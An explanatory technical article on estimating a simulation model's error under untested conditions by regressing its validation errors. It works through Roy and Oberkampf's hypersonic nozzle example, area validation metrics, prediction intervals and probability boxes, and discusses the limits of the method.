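# Estimating a model's error under untested conditions by regressing its validation errors

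## Validation, error and the conditions a model was tested under

Engineers use computer models to predict how a structure, a flow or a machine will behave, and they check those models by comparing the output with measurements. The measurements rarely cover every condition in which the model will be used. Some conditions cost too much to test, and others involve a machine that hasn't been built yet. To estimate the model's error in untested conditions, engineers can fit a curve to the errors seen in testing as a function of the test conditions (an *error regression*). They then extend the curve to the conditions of use, with an uncertainty interval that widens with distance from the tested conditions. The approach comes from engineering simulation, and researchers apply related methods to predictive maps, materials models and AI systems.

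Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, give the example of a hypersonic wind tunnel, in which air cools as it speeds up through a nozzle. Below 80 K the air can condense, which spoils the flow and can damage whatever stands in it. A model computes the temperature. The model's error can be calculated at supply pressures of 7, 10 and 12 megapascals (MPa), where the example has measurements, but the decision depends on its error at 20 MPa, where the tunnel is to run and there are no measurements. Roy and Oberkampf invented the measurements, so the example illustrates a procedure but is not evidence that the procedure works.

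### Verification, calibration and validation

A simulated temperature can differ from the true one because the equations simplify the physics, because the computer solves them only approximately, or because nobody knew the right inputs. Engineers try to distinguish these causes, and much of their vocabulary exists to do so.

*Verification* is the check that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, and it needs no experiment. A common test is to repeat the calculation on finer and finer grids, checking that the answer settles. In the nozzle case, it moved by about 0.5 K when the grid went from 128 to 256 cells, and by about 0.1 K at the next doubling. NASA (2026), in its handbook for models and simulations, puts verification before any comparison with measurements. Engineers who reverse the order may blame the model's design for a mismatch caused by a programming mistake, or may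 accept a model whose errors they have not all found. If a coarse grid produced part of the error at the three tested pressures, an error regression will include that part in its estimate for the fourth, as though it came from the model's physics.

*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until its output agrees better with data. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) uses a model of falling balls with two adjustable parameters, gravity and a friction coefficient. The analyst starts with wide ranges for both (8 to 12 meters per second squared for gravity) and narrows them using measured drop times. The model then fits those drop times well because it was tuned to fit them. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, therefore hold that calibration by itself gives no estimate of accuracy. The analyst still has to compare the modified model with new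 data.

Roy and Oberkampf define *validation* narrowly, as assessing a model's accuracy by comparing simulation results with experimental measurements. Oberkampf repeated the point in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS: validation is "not a statement of good, bad, or adequate". Under this definition, an engineer can validate a model and find that it is poor.

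NASA defines a model's domain of validation more narrowly than Oberkampf does, as the region of inputs where the model's results "compare favorably" with the reference data. A test that the model failed would fall outside this domain, but Oberkampf's would include it as a point with a large error. Error regression should use Oberkampf's definition, because an analyst who drops the conditions where the model did badly and fits a curve to the rest will understate the model's error.

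### The validation domain and the application domain

*Conditions* are the inputs that describe a test or a use. Each test is a point in a space with one axis per input. The nozzle example has one axis, pressure, and the falling-ball example needs at least three: drop height, radius and density.

Strictly speaking, a model is validated only at the points where someone took measurements. The *validation domain* is the region those points enclose. The *application domain* is the range of conditions in which people will use the model, and an *application point* is one set of conditions in that range for which no measurement exists, such as 20 MPa in the wind tunnel. Estimating the error is interpolation between tested points and extrapolation beyond them. How much of each the engineer needs depends on how the two domains overlap. In the table, the nozzle's tested range stays at 7 to 12 MPa while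 the range of use varies.

| How the domains lie | Pressures in use | What the error estimate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Application domain inside validation domain | 8 to 11 MPa | Interpolation only |
| Validation domain inside application domain | 5 to 20 MPa | Interpolation in the middle, extrapolation at both ends |
| Partial overlap | 10 to 20 MPa | Interpolation up to 12 MPa, extrapolation above |
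| No overlap | 18 to 22 MPa | Extrapolation throughout |

To predict a temperature at an untested condition, the engineer runs the simulation at that condition and interpolates only the model's error, as Oberkampf explains in the NAFEMS interview. With measurements alone, the engineer would interpolate between the measured temperatures themselves. Outside the tested range, the model still predicts the temperature from its physics, and a separate, much cruder regression extrapolates the error.

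When a model has several inputs, a new case can fall inside the tested range on some and outside it on others. In the National Research Council's example, experimenters drop a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 meters, and want to predict the drop time of a softball from 100 meters. The softball's radius and density fall within the triangle formed by the three tested balls, so the prediction is an interpolation in radius and density but an extrapolation in height. The softball also has a different surface, and the model has no input for surface texture. In 2012 the council said that how to adjust predictions and uncertainties for such differences was an open question, and it found no agreed mathematical framework for judging the quality of an extrapolation.

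### Two equations and three steps

Write *x* for a set of tested conditions, *m*(*x*) for the model's output there and *r*(*x*) for what happens in reality. Where measurements exist, the error is a subtraction:

*e*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) − *r*(*x*)

The measured value stands in for *r*(*x*), and the result is the *validation error*. A positive error means that the model's output is too high. Now let *x*\* be an application point. The same relation, turned round, gives the quantity that the engineer wants:

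*r*(*x*\*) = *m*(*x*\*) − *e*(*x*\*)

Running the model gives *m*(*x*\*). The other two terms are unknown, and one equation cannot determine both. The value of *e*(*x*\*) must come from another source, and the validation errors are the obvious one.

Three steps connect the equations. The analyst first *learns* the error by fitting a function to the pairs of tested conditions and validation errors. The analyst then *infers* the error at *x*\* by evaluating that function there, preferably with an interval for the uncertainty of the fit. Finally, the analyst *combines* the inferred error with the model's prediction, either by subtracting it from the prediction (*bias correction*) or by leaving the prediction unchanged and widening its interval (*uncertainty widening*).

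Fitting a curve to the model's errors, rather than to the measurements themselves, is attractive because the model already accounts for most of the variation and the errors are usually smaller than the measurements. The National Research Council argues, about a model of a car's suspension, that a doubtful extrapolation of the error does less harm because the simulation supplies most of the prediction. This argument is fair as long as the error stays small compared with the output.

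The regression can't be relied on when something new happens outside the tested range. The council warns that a model may lack a process that hardly mattered in the tests but matters a great deal in use. In the nozzle example, Roy and Oberkampf could safely assume that the thin layer of slow air along the wall flows smoothly at 7, 10 and 12 MPa. At 20 MPa it may be turbulent, which narrows the effective channel, so they entered this as an uncertain input. If they had overlooked it, the errors at the lower pressures would not have revealed it.

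The falling-ball example is a milder case. The council adds a correction proportional to drop height to a model that includes gravity but not air resistance. The corrected model matches the tested drops much better, but the correction does not come from the physics of drag, and the council regards the model's predictions for greater heights as suspect.

The first equation is also hard to apply in practice because a measurement can differ from reality. Gregory Westwater, the engineer who interviewed Oberkampf for NAFEMS, described tests in which a model came within 5% under eight conditions and was 15% off under one, until two repeats of the odd test resolved the disagreement. A regression on the original nine errors would have been skewed by a bad measurement. The National Research Council accordingly recommends repeating tests under the same conditions, and considers it often better to know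 reality well at a few conditions than vaguely at many. Error regression also needs tests spread across the range of conditions, so a fixed test budget has to cover both repeats and new conditions.

### Kinds of uncertainty

The interval around an inferred error mixes uncertainties of different kinds, and engineers represent them differently.

*Aleatory uncertainty* comes from random variation. For example, parts made to a nominal length of 0.5 meters vary in actual length. Measuring more parts gives a better estimate of this variation but doesn't reduce it. A probability distribution describes the variation. In the nozzle example, the supply air temperature varies from run to run around 1,200 K, with a standard deviation of 40 K.

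*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning more can reduce it. Nobody knows the state of the air along the nozzle wall at 20 MPa, so the effective radius of the test section could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.14 meters. Roy and Oberkampf describe this with an interval alone, without treating any value inside it as more likely than another. Bayesian statisticians would put a probability distribution over the interval to express degrees of belief. The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. If the factory has measured only three parts, the lengths still vary at random, but their distribution is also poorly known.

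*Model-form uncertainty* is uncertainty about the output that comes from the model's assumptions and simplifications. For example, an equation for a bending beam may assume small deflections, and an engineer who applies it to a large deflection does not know how large the error will be. Roy and Oberkampf class this uncertainty as epistemic because better physics or more experiments would reduce it. Validation errors are the main evidence about its size. NAFEMS describes it as the unknown that quickly comes to dominate as conditions move away from the tested region and simplifications no longer hold.

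Engineers use cumulative distributions to show random variation and ignorance in one picture. A *cumulative distribution* gives, for each value, the probability that the quantity is no larger than that value. If four measurements are 80, 81, 83 and 84 K, the curve rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, one at each measurement, and is 0.5 at 82 K.

If an input such as the nozzle radius is known only as an interval, each possible radius, combined with the random variation in air temperature, gives its own curve. The outermost curves form a *probability box*, a pair of cumulative distributions that bound every distribution compatible with what is known. The width of the box at a given probability is a range of values, and its height at a given value is a range of probabilities.

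Roy and Oberkampf show how to read a box using the example of a beam that must bend by less than 5 mm with a probability of at least 0.95. Suppose the two curves have values of 0.90 and 0.98 at 5 mm. The true probability may well exceed 0.95, but the engineer can be sure only that it is at least 0.90, so the beam does not meet the requirement.

### Why one verdict or one average is not enough

The National Research Council finds that a statement of validation has to name the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the domain where both apply. It rejects the simpler practice of declaring a model valid, without these details, when its test errors stay within a tolerance. Statistical tests of whether the error is zero do not justify such a declaration either, because their outcome depends heavily on the amount and quality of data. A badly biased model can pass if the measurements are noisy, and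 a large set of precise measurements can make a very useful model fail.

Sometimes an average error is all one needs. The council compares two ways of forecasting the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Ninety percent of actual highs fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast, and within 14°F of a forecast that repeated the current day's high. Forecasters make such predictions daily under much the same range of conditions, so past errors indicate future errors well enough.

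That reasoning fails when a model is used under conditions that differ from its tests, because accuracy varies with conditions. Oberkampf told NAFEMS that an engineer who assesses a model at five conditions will find five different accuracies, since the model's assumptions hold better under some conditions than others. In the suspension study, engineers found the model's error tolerable along the stretch of test track except for a spike at the pothole, the event they had built the model to predict, and averaging the error over the track would have hidden that spike.

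An average also hides how the error changes with the test conditions. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 K at three increasing pressures have a mean of 2 K, but the trend suggests an error above 3 K at a still higher pressure. According to ASME (2026), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' VVUQ 20 standard quantifies accuracy at a specified validation point, while VVUQ 20.1 combines several points or variables into a global assessment. Error regression needs the errors at the separate points, because a global figure doesn't show the trend between them.

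Roy and Oberkampf list four options for when the application domain extends beyond the validation domain. The engineer can ignore the model's error, calibrate the model at the tested conditions and hope the calibration holds elsewhere, extrapolate the error, or run more experiments. More experiments would be the most direct remedy, but testing the whole range of use is generally too expensive and sometimes impossible.

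## How the error regression is calculated

Roy and Oberkampf recommend extrapolating the error, and their 2011 framework gives a procedure for it. The engineer works through five steps:

1. At each tested condition, compute the *area validation metric*, which measures how far the simulated outputs lie from the measured ones.
2. Fit a line to these values as a function of the conditions.
3. Extend the line to the application point and calculate a *prediction interval* there, a range meant to contain one new observation with a stated probability.
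4. Take the upper end of that interval as the model-form uncertainty.
5. Run the model at the application point with its uncertain inputs to get a probability box, then move both sides of the box outward by the model-form uncertainty and by an allowance for numerical error.

In the hypersonic nozzle example, the engineers want 95% confidence that the air entering the test section will be at least 80 K when the supply pressure is 20 MPa. One run of the model with nominal inputs gives 85.3 K, about 6% above the limit. That run doesn't account for variation in the supply air, uncertainty in the nozzle radius or error in the model itself.

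### The area validation metric

The supply temperature varies from run to run, so the model and the experiment each give a spread of temperatures. The engineer therefore has to compare two distributions instead of subtracting one number from another.

Let *y* be a value of the output, here a temperature. *F*(*y*) is the cumulative distribution of the simulated temperatures, and *S*ₙ(*y*) is that of the *n* measured ones, a staircase that rises by 1/*n* at each measurement. The metric *d* is the area between the two curves:

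*d* = ∫ |*F*(*y*) − *S*ₙ(*y*)| d*y*

The vertical bars make the gap positive whichever curve is higher, and the integral runs over all values of *y*. Probability has no units, so the area has the same units as the output, kelvin.

When there are as many simulated values as measured ones, one can find the area by sorting both lists, pairing them off and averaging the absolute differences. Suppose the measurements are 80, 81, 83 and 84 K. If four simulation runs give 82, 83, 85 and 86 K, every pair differs by 2 K, so *d* is 2 K. If all four runs give 82 K instead, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2 K. The simulated and measured averages then agree exactly, but *d* is still 1.5 K because the metric also measures differences in spread.

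*Validation of imprecise probability models* (Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg) argues for this metric partly because engineers can read it like an ordinary difference between two numbers. When the prediction and the observation are both single values, the metric equals the distance between them. It also works with a single measurement. If the predicted distribution is centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the one observation is 4, the metric is 2. Two analysts with the same data will get the same answer because the formula has no settings to choose.

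The metric can still mislead. Ferson and colleagues describe a weather model that is out of phase with the seasons, predicting summer temperatures in winter and winter temperatures in summer. Over a whole year, its distribution of temperatures could match the observed one perfectly, giving an area of zero. Error regression avoids this problem as long as the analyst computes a separate metric for each test condition instead of pooling the conditions.

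Measurement noise is harder to avoid. It widens the measured distribution, and Roy and Oberkampf concede that the metric wrongly includes this extra spread as model error because the model does not simulate the instruments. Scarce data also tend to raise the metric. In *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, Roy and Balch (2012) acknowledge that it does not distinguish good agreement with few measurements from poor agreement with many, since either can produce a high value.

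Poorly recorded test conditions can instead make the estimated error too low. If the experimenters know an input only as an interval, the simulation gives a probability box, and the metric is the smallest area between the box and the measurements, which is zero for a measurement inside the box. Roy and Oberkampf consider this leeway appropriate because such a test provides no evidence against the model. But the regression treats the zero as a data point, so a few poorly recorded tests could lower the regression line and make the model look more accurate than anyone has shown it to be.

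The three nozzle tests avoid this problem because the supply temperature is their only uncertain input. At 10 MPa, Roy and Oberkampf use ten measurements ranging from 78.5 to 86.4 K, with an average of 82.4 K. The model's temperatures center on about 85.3 K, and the metric is 2.89 K. Nearly all of that area comes from the model being too warm, so the metric almost equals the difference between the averages. The metric is 3.1 K at 7 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa.

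Roy and Oberkampf made these synthetic measurements by adding an assumed bias and random error to the model's output. They made none for 20 MPa, so the example has no data for checking the extrapolated error.

### Fitting the line

Write *x* for the supply pressure in MPa and *N* for the number of tests, here three. Test *i* has pressure *x*ᵢ and metric *d*ᵢ. Roy and Oberkampf fit a straight line by least squares, choosing the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The fitted metric, written *d̂*, is

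*d̂*(*x*) = 3.518 − 0.0608*x*

The metric thus falls by about 0.06 K for each additional megapascal, and at 20 MPa the line gives 2.30 K.

The scatter of the points around the line is

*s* = √[Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̂*(*x*ᵢ))² / (*N* − 2)]

where Σ means a sum over the tests. The divisor is *N* − 2 because the analyst has already used the data to estimate two numbers, the intercept and the slope. The three points lie within 0.02 K of the line, and *s* is 0.0243 K.

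Roy and Oberkampf chose a straight line for simplicity and allow other shapes where the data justify them. Three tests are too few to show which shape is right. A parabola would pass exactly through all three points and give an estimated error of 2.84 K at 20 MPa, about half a kelvin more than the line, but it would leave no scatter from which to calculate an interval.

### The prediction interval at 20 MPa

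The line has an uncertain height and an uncertain slope, and a new test would not fall exactly on it anyway. The standard formula for a prediction interval, as given in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, includes all of this. At the application point *x*\*, the interval is *d̂*(*x*\*) ± *P*, with a half-width of

*P* = *t* · *s* · √[1 + 1/*N* + (*x*\* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²]

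Here *x̄* is the average tested pressure, 9.67 MPa. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from few points. The value of *t* depends on the chosen confidence level and on *N* − 2, the *degrees of freedom*. For 95% confidence, *t* is 12.71 with three tests, which leave one degree of freedom. It would be 3.18 with five tests and would approach 1.96 with very many.

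Under the square root, the 1 is for the scatter of the new test itself, and 1/*N* is for the uncertain height of the line. The last term is for the uncertain slope. It grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the tests and shrinks when the tests are more spread out. At 20 MPa, the three terms are 1, 0.33 and 8.43, so the distance from the tests dominates. Their sum is 9.76, with a square root of 3.12, and the half-width is

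*P* = 12.71 × 0.0243 × 3.12 ≈ 0.97 K

The interval for the metric is therefore 2.30 ± 0.97 K. Roy and Oberkampf use only its upper end, since a larger metric means a worse model. They define the model-form uncertainty *U* as

*U* = max(*d̂*(*x*\*), 0) + *P*

which gives 2.30 + 0.97 = 3.27 K. The maximum is there because an area cannot be negative but a falling line eventually is. This one would reach zero at about 58 MPa. Beyond that pressure, the formula sets the fitted part to zero and keeps the half-width.

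Applying the same formula at other pressures shows how the two parts of *U* combine.

| Supply pressure (MPa) | Fitted metric (K) | Half-width *P* (K) | Model-form uncertainty *U* (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.09 | 0.43 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.36 | 3.27 |
| 12 | 2.79 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| 15 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 3.19 |
| 20 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 3.27 |

The half-width more than doubles between 12 and 20 MPa, but the downward trend cancels nearly all of the increase. The allowance at 20 MPa is the same as at 10 MPa, where there is a test, and smaller than at 7 MPa. So the allowance for error does not necessarily grow farther from the tests, even though the interval widens. Here the engineer is assuming that the model keeps improving as the pressure rises, and the only evidence for this is the three points invented for the example.

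The half-width is also very sensitive to scatter. With these three test pressures, the half-width at 20 MPa is almost 40 times *s*. If the metric at 10 MPa had been 3.00 K instead of 2.89 K, *U* would have been about 4.9 K instead of 3.27 K. Real experiments would easily produce that 0.11 K difference, because the average of ten measurements as spread out as those at 10 MPa has a standard error of about 0.7 K. Metrics from three real tests would be very unlikely to fall this close to a straight line, so an engineer should expect a much wider interval from them, quite possibly too wide to be useful.

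Roy and Balch apply the same method, again with synthetic measurements, to a case where the error rises. Their model predicts the thrust of a supersonic nozzle in newtons (N). Tests at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 MPa give metrics of 23.0, 25.0, 24.0, 26.2 and 28.8 N, and the application point is 6 MPa. The fitted line, 20.28 + 2.56*x*, gives 35.6 N at 6 MPa. Adding the interval's half-width of 9.7 N gives a model-form uncertainty of 45.3 N, well above any error seen in the tests. (The paper gives *t* as 12.71, but its result of 9.7 N corresponds to 3.18, the correct value for five tests.) The scatter is proportionally larger than in the temperature example, and the application point is twice the highest tested pressure, but the two additional tests limit the interval's width by cutting *t* to a quarter.

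### From the model's inputs to a probability box

So far the calculation has used only the tests. The engineer must still run the model at 20 MPa, with two uncertain inputs: a randomly varying supply temperature and an interval for the effective radius of the test section.

Roy and Oberkampf separate these with two nested loops. In the outer loop, they divide the range of radii into ten parts and pick one radius from each, including both endpoints of the range. In the inner loop, they run the model at each radius for 100 randomly drawn supply temperatures, which gives one cumulative distribution per radius. The ten distributions together span the probability box.

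A more familiar approach is to treat every radius in the range as equally likely and draw it at random too, which gives a single curve. Roy and Balch show the effect of this assumption in the thrust example, where the exit radius is uncertain for the same reason. If every radius is assumed equally likely, the engineer would report a thrust of at least 2,688.8 N with 95% confidence. With an interval for the radius, the figure is 2,647.6 N. The extra 41 N comes entirely from assuming, without evidence, that every radius is equally likely.

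### The allowance for numerical error

Roy and Oberkampf ran the nozzle model on a grid of 128 cells because they needed many runs. Grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells gave temperatures of 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. The second doubling changed the temperature by 0.130 K, almost exactly a quarter as much as the first, and the error of this kind of numerical scheme should shrink at that rate.

Because the pattern is regular, the limit of the sequence on an infinitely fine grid can be estimated. If each further change is a quarter of the last, the remaining changes add up to a third of 0.130 K, giving a limit of 85.998 K. The 128-cell answer is 0.691 K below this. Multiplying the difference by a safety factor of 1.25 gives a numerical uncertainty of 0.86 K.

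They then add it to the model-form uncertainty:

3.27 + 0.86 = 4.13 K

Simple addition is cautious because it allows for both errors being at their largest and in the same direction. Roy and Oberkampf (2012) concede that uncertainties do not necessarily add this way.

### Reading the result

The engineer moves the left side of the box 4.13 K toward lower temperatures and the right side 4.13 K toward higher ones. The model predicted too high a temperature in the test at 10 MPa, so that test supports the move toward lower temperatures far better than the move toward higher ones. But the area metric has no sign, so it doesn't record the direction of the error. *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) uses a modified metric that keeps the two directions separate.

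At 80 K, the right side of the widened box gives a probability of essentially zero that the temperature is lower, and the left side gives 0.25. Roy and Oberkampf conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of falling below 80 K is between 0 and 25%. The 95% refers to the interval around the error regression and holds only if the regression's assumptions do, while the 25% refers to variation from run to run. The engineers can therefore count on only a 75% chance of avoiding condensation, so the tunnel does not meet the requirement.

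The 25% appears somewhat low. On the left side of the box, the model's temperatures are close to a normal distribution with a mean of 85.3 K and a standard deviation of 2.84 K. About 3% of that distribution lies below 80 K. Shifting it by the model-form uncertainty alone raises the share to 24%, and shifting it by the full 4.13 K raises it to about 34%. Random error in curves built from 100 runs each might explain part of the gap between 25% and 34%. Both figures are far above the 5% that the requirement allows. The tunnel would have passed with the uncertain inputs alone, at about 3%. Adding only the numerical allowance would raise the share to about 6%, which narrowly fails, so most of the shortfall comes from the model-form uncertainty.

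The thrust example turns out the same way. The nozzle has to produce at least 2,600 N with 95% confidence. Roy and Balch get a minimum of 2,647.6 N when they consider only the uncertain inputs, but adding the model-form and numerical uncertainties lowers it to 2,565.5 N, so the nozzle no longer meets the requirement.

For the wind tunnel, Roy and Oberkampf propose raising the nominal supply temperature. Using the normal approximation, about 1,250 K would be enough if the 4.13 K allowance stayed the same. Applying that allowance at 1,250 K is another small extrapolation, because every test had a nominal supply temperature of 1,200 K and the regression's only input is pressure.

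### The boundary layer

The tests and the application differ in more than pressure. The thin layer of slow air along the nozzle wall, called the *boundary layer*, is smooth (*laminar*) in all three tests but may be turbulent at 20 MPa.

A line through the three metrics extends the model's error to higher pressure as if the boundary layer stayed laminar, so Roy and Oberkampf account for possible turbulence through the model's inputs. They simulated the layer separately as fully laminar and as fully turbulent. The layer takes up space, which reduces the effective radius of the test section to 0.14 m in the laminar case and 0.13 m in the turbulent one. They expect the radius to lie between these values if the flow becomes turbulent partway along the nozzle, so they represent it as an interval, which enters the result through the probability box.

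The interval happens not to affect the 25%. Air cools as it expands, and turbulence effectively narrows the test section, so the air has less room to expand and stays warmer. By the standard equations for such a nozzle, the nominal temperature is about 91 K at a radius of 0.13 m and about 86 K at 0.14 m. The cold side of the box therefore comes from the laminar case, which the tests cover. In the thrust example, however, a smaller exit radius reduces the thrust, so a turbulent layer would bring the nozzle closer to failing its requirement.

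This treatment works because the authors knew about turbulence and could calculate its effect on the radius. If turbulence also changed the temperature in a way the model leaves out, neither the interval nor the regression would include that effect. Roy and Balch state that the extrapolation does not account for different physical phenomena at the application point. In such cases, they suggest asking experts how much to adjust the uncertainty, which replaces a statistical estimate with a judgment.

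### Why the authors widen the interval instead of recalibrating

Adjusting the model to match the measured average can hide an error without correcting it. In the nozzle example, the model is 2.9 K too warm at 10 MPa, and increasing the test section radius to roughly 0.146 m would cool the simulated air by about that much. But the boundary-layer simulations give a radius between 0.13 and 0.14 m. The wrong radius would be canceling some other error at 10 MPa, and the two might not cancel at 20 MPa.

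Choudhary and colleagues say that problems often arise when engineers calibrate a model to remove its error and then use it outside the range of the data. Roy and Balch note that the engineer would also need new experiments to estimate the adjusted model's error.

Roy and Oberkampf also worry that if the analyst immediately tunes away every mismatch, the person responsible for the tunnel gets a prediction with no sign that the model ever disagreed with an experiment. In the widened box, the model-form uncertainty appears as a separate band next to the bands for the inputs and the grid, so that person can see whether it would be best to pay for more tests, a finer grid or better knowledge of the boundary layer. Roy and Oberkampf believe analysts tend to understate uncertainty, especially in large extrapolations, and consider the wider interval most important where lives or public safety are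 at stake.

Roy and Balch say calibration may be appropriate when data on the system are plentiful and the application point lies inside the validation domain. Given thrust tests from 1 to 3 MPa, they would consider calibrating for a prediction at 1.8 MPa but not for one at 6 MPa. The framework also lets an engineer use some measurements to calibrate the model and the rest to estimate the remaining error, but tests at only three pressures provide little data to split.

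Choudhary and colleagues accept that this caution makes their uncertainties larger than those from a traditional analysis, sometimes much larger. They argue that this is right when the uncertainty comes mainly from lack of knowledge. The argument is strongest for the nozzle's boundary layer, which the engineers know very little about. It is weaker for the model's bias, because the test at 10 MPa gave them evidence of its direction as well as its size.

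### Where the procedure does not apply

The regression needs measurements of the same output that the engineer wants to predict. Temperature errors at 7, 10 and 12 MPa give an estimate of the temperature error at 20 MPa, but not of the error in air speed or wall pressure. The quantity that matters is often hard to measure, which limits where the regression can be used. In the fictional storage-tank problem that Choudhary and colleagues analyze, the main concern is stress in the tank walls, which none of the tests measured directly.

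The measurements must also come from a closely related system. Roy and Oberkampf exclude cases where most of the data come from distantly related systems, such as separate components of a machine that nobody has yet tested as a whole. The formula for *P* requires a distance along an axis such as pressure, and there is no such distance between a component and a complete machine.

Even where the procedure applies, Roy and Oberkampf use the word "accuracy" only for conditions where someone has compared the model with measurements. The 2.89 K at 10 MPa is therefore an assessment of accuracy, while the 3.27 K at 20 MPa is only an estimate of uncertainty.

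## What the prediction interval guarantees

The interval at 20 MPa in the nozzle example, 2.30 ± 0.97 K, is a 95% prediction interval. Suppose the engineers repeated the three tests many times, each time fitting a new line, calculating a new interval at 20 MPa, and then running a test at that pressure. If the formula's assumptions hold, the metric from the 20 MPa test would fall inside the new interval in 95% of the repetitions. In another 2.5% it would lie above the interval's upper end, which sets the model-form uncertainty.

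### The assumptions behind the 95%

Penn State gives four conditions for using the formula. The trend must have the assumed form, here a straight line, and the deviations of the individual metrics from it must be independent, equally spread at every pressure, and normally distributed. Penn State also requires the new point to lie within the scope of the model, roughly the region the data cover. An engineer who extends the line from 12 to 20 MPa violates this requirement and has to assume that the four conditions still hold at 20 MPa.

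Inside the tested range, an engineer with enough data can check most of the interval's assumptions. If the true trend curves, the residuals (the vertical distances from the points to the fitted line) tend to have one sign at both ends and the other in the middle. Repeated tests at several pressures show whether the spread is the same at each. Independence is harder to check. If every test relies on the same miscalibrated thermometer, all the metrics shift together, and the scatter around the line doesn't reveal the shift.

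The University of Texas at Austin's *Using Statistics* explains that normality matters more for a prediction interval than for an interval around an average. A fitted line combines many measurements, and such combinations tend toward a normal distribution even when single measurements don't follow one. A single new observation isn't combined with others, so any departure from normality remains. Area metrics cannot be exactly normal, because an area is never negative.

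None of these checks is possible with only three tests. A regression line fitted to points at 7, 10 and 12 MPa always leaves residuals in the ratio 2 : −5 : 3, whatever the data. Only their overall size and sign can vary, so noise, curvature or one bad measurement would all produce the same pattern.

Nobody can check whether the conditions hold beyond the tested range without running a test there. Easterling's 2001 report for Sandia National Laboratories, *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Methods*, points out that scientific theory may justify extending a model to new conditions but gives no basis for extending its errors, which come from whatever the theory leaves out. The assumption that the trend in the errors stays straight must be "subject-matter-based, not statistical".

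Easterling's example shows how much the assumption of equal spread can matter. In six tests, experimenters fired aluminum pellets at aluminum plates, three at particle velocities near 2,000 meters per second and three near 3,000. Easterling wanted to predict the speed of the resulting shock wave at 3,500. A line refitted to the six tests gives 9,813 ± 437 meters per second if the scatter is constant, but ± 725 if it grows in proportion to particle velocity. The six tests could not settle which was right. The full set of 232 tests, which an analyst with a small budget would not have had, strongly indicated that the scatter grows. (Easterling fitted measured speeds, not model errors, but the model's own output is almost a straight line, so regressing the errors would give nearly the same intervals.)

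### Leverage

The formula for the half-width extends to any number of conditions:

*P* = *t* · *s* · √(1 + *h*)

The quantity *h* is the *leverage* of the application point. It measures how far the point lies from the tests, taking into account how they are spread. In matrix notation,

*h* = **x**\*ᵀ(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**\*

where **X** has one row per test, containing a 1 followed by that test's conditions, and **x**\* is the same kind of list for the application point. With *N* tests and *k* conditions, *t* and *s* have *N* − *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, so each added condition uses one up.

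Leverage is never more than 1 at the tested points. In the nozzle example, it is 0.89 at 7 MPa, 0.34 at 10 MPa and 0.76 at 12 MPa, but 8.76 at the untested pressure of 20 MPa.

Leverage is most useful when there are several conditions, because a point can lie within the tested range of each one and still be far from every test. Suppose engineers test at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 MPa with supply temperatures of 1,150, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,250 K, respectively, so that high pressures mostly go with high temperatures. A use at 12 MPa and 1,300 K has a leverage of 0.64, which is within the range of the tests' own leverages. A use at 12 MPa and 1,100 K has a leverage of 4.2, because the engineers have tested that pressure and that temperature separately but never in a similar combination.

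The National Research Council found that nearness to the tests lacked a rigorous definition. Leverage supplies one, but only for an assumed trend. It measures how uncertain the line's coefficients make the estimate if the line is right, but does not show whether the line is right. Plain distance can count changes in conditions that don't matter. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) observe in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that if a quantity depends on only one condition, one can move far along the others without harm.

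### How fragile the interval is with three tests

The previous section showed that a slightly worse result at 10 MPa would widen the interval, but a slightly better one can widen it too. If the metric there were 2.80 K instead of 2.89 K, the half-width at 20 MPa would rise from 0.97 to 3.86 K, and the model-form uncertainty from 3.27 to 6.11 K.

This happens because the half-width is proportional to the vertical distance between the middle point and the line joining the outer two. That line passes through 2.92 K at 10 MPa. The original metric is 0.03 K below it and the changed one 0.12 K below, four times as far. If the metric had been exactly 2.92 K, the three points would have lined up and the half-width would have been zero.

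Even if every assumption holds, three tests estimate the scatter so poorly that the interval's width depends largely on chance. Across the imagined repetitions, the widest interval would be about 31 times as wide as the narrowest, even after excluding the narrowest 5% and the widest 5%. The 95% coverage is an average over all repetitions, and narrow intervals miss the new metric more often. If the noise were 0.7 K, as expected from ten real measurements per test, scatter as small as the example's would occur in only about 3% of repetitions, and the resulting interval of ±0.97 K would contain the new metric only about a third of the time.

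### When the trend is wrong

More tests would remove this instability, but they would not correct a wrong trend. Suppose the true error is a straight line plus 0.01*x*², where *x* is the pressure in MPa, and the measurements have no noise. A straight line fitted to tests at 7, 10 and 12 MPa will then be off by 1.08 K at 20 MPa. The interval's half-width there is 1.93 K, so it still contains the true error, but only because the formula treats the small residuals caused by the curvature as random scatter and multiplies them by the large *t* value for three tests.

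If the engineer runs eleven evenly spaced tests from 7 to 12 MPa, the line still misses by 1.08 K, but the interval's half-width falls to 0.12 K, so the miss is almost nine times the half-width. More tests in the same range would narrow the interval further without changing the bias.

Without noise, the engineer would notice the curve in the residuals, but a random scatter of 0.1 K is enough to hide it. With that scatter, the standard error of a curvature coefficient estimated from the eleven tests is 0.014, more than the true coefficient of 0.01. The straight line's nominal 95% interval would have a half-width of about 0.5 K and would contain a new metric at 20 MPa in only one or two cases out of a hundred.

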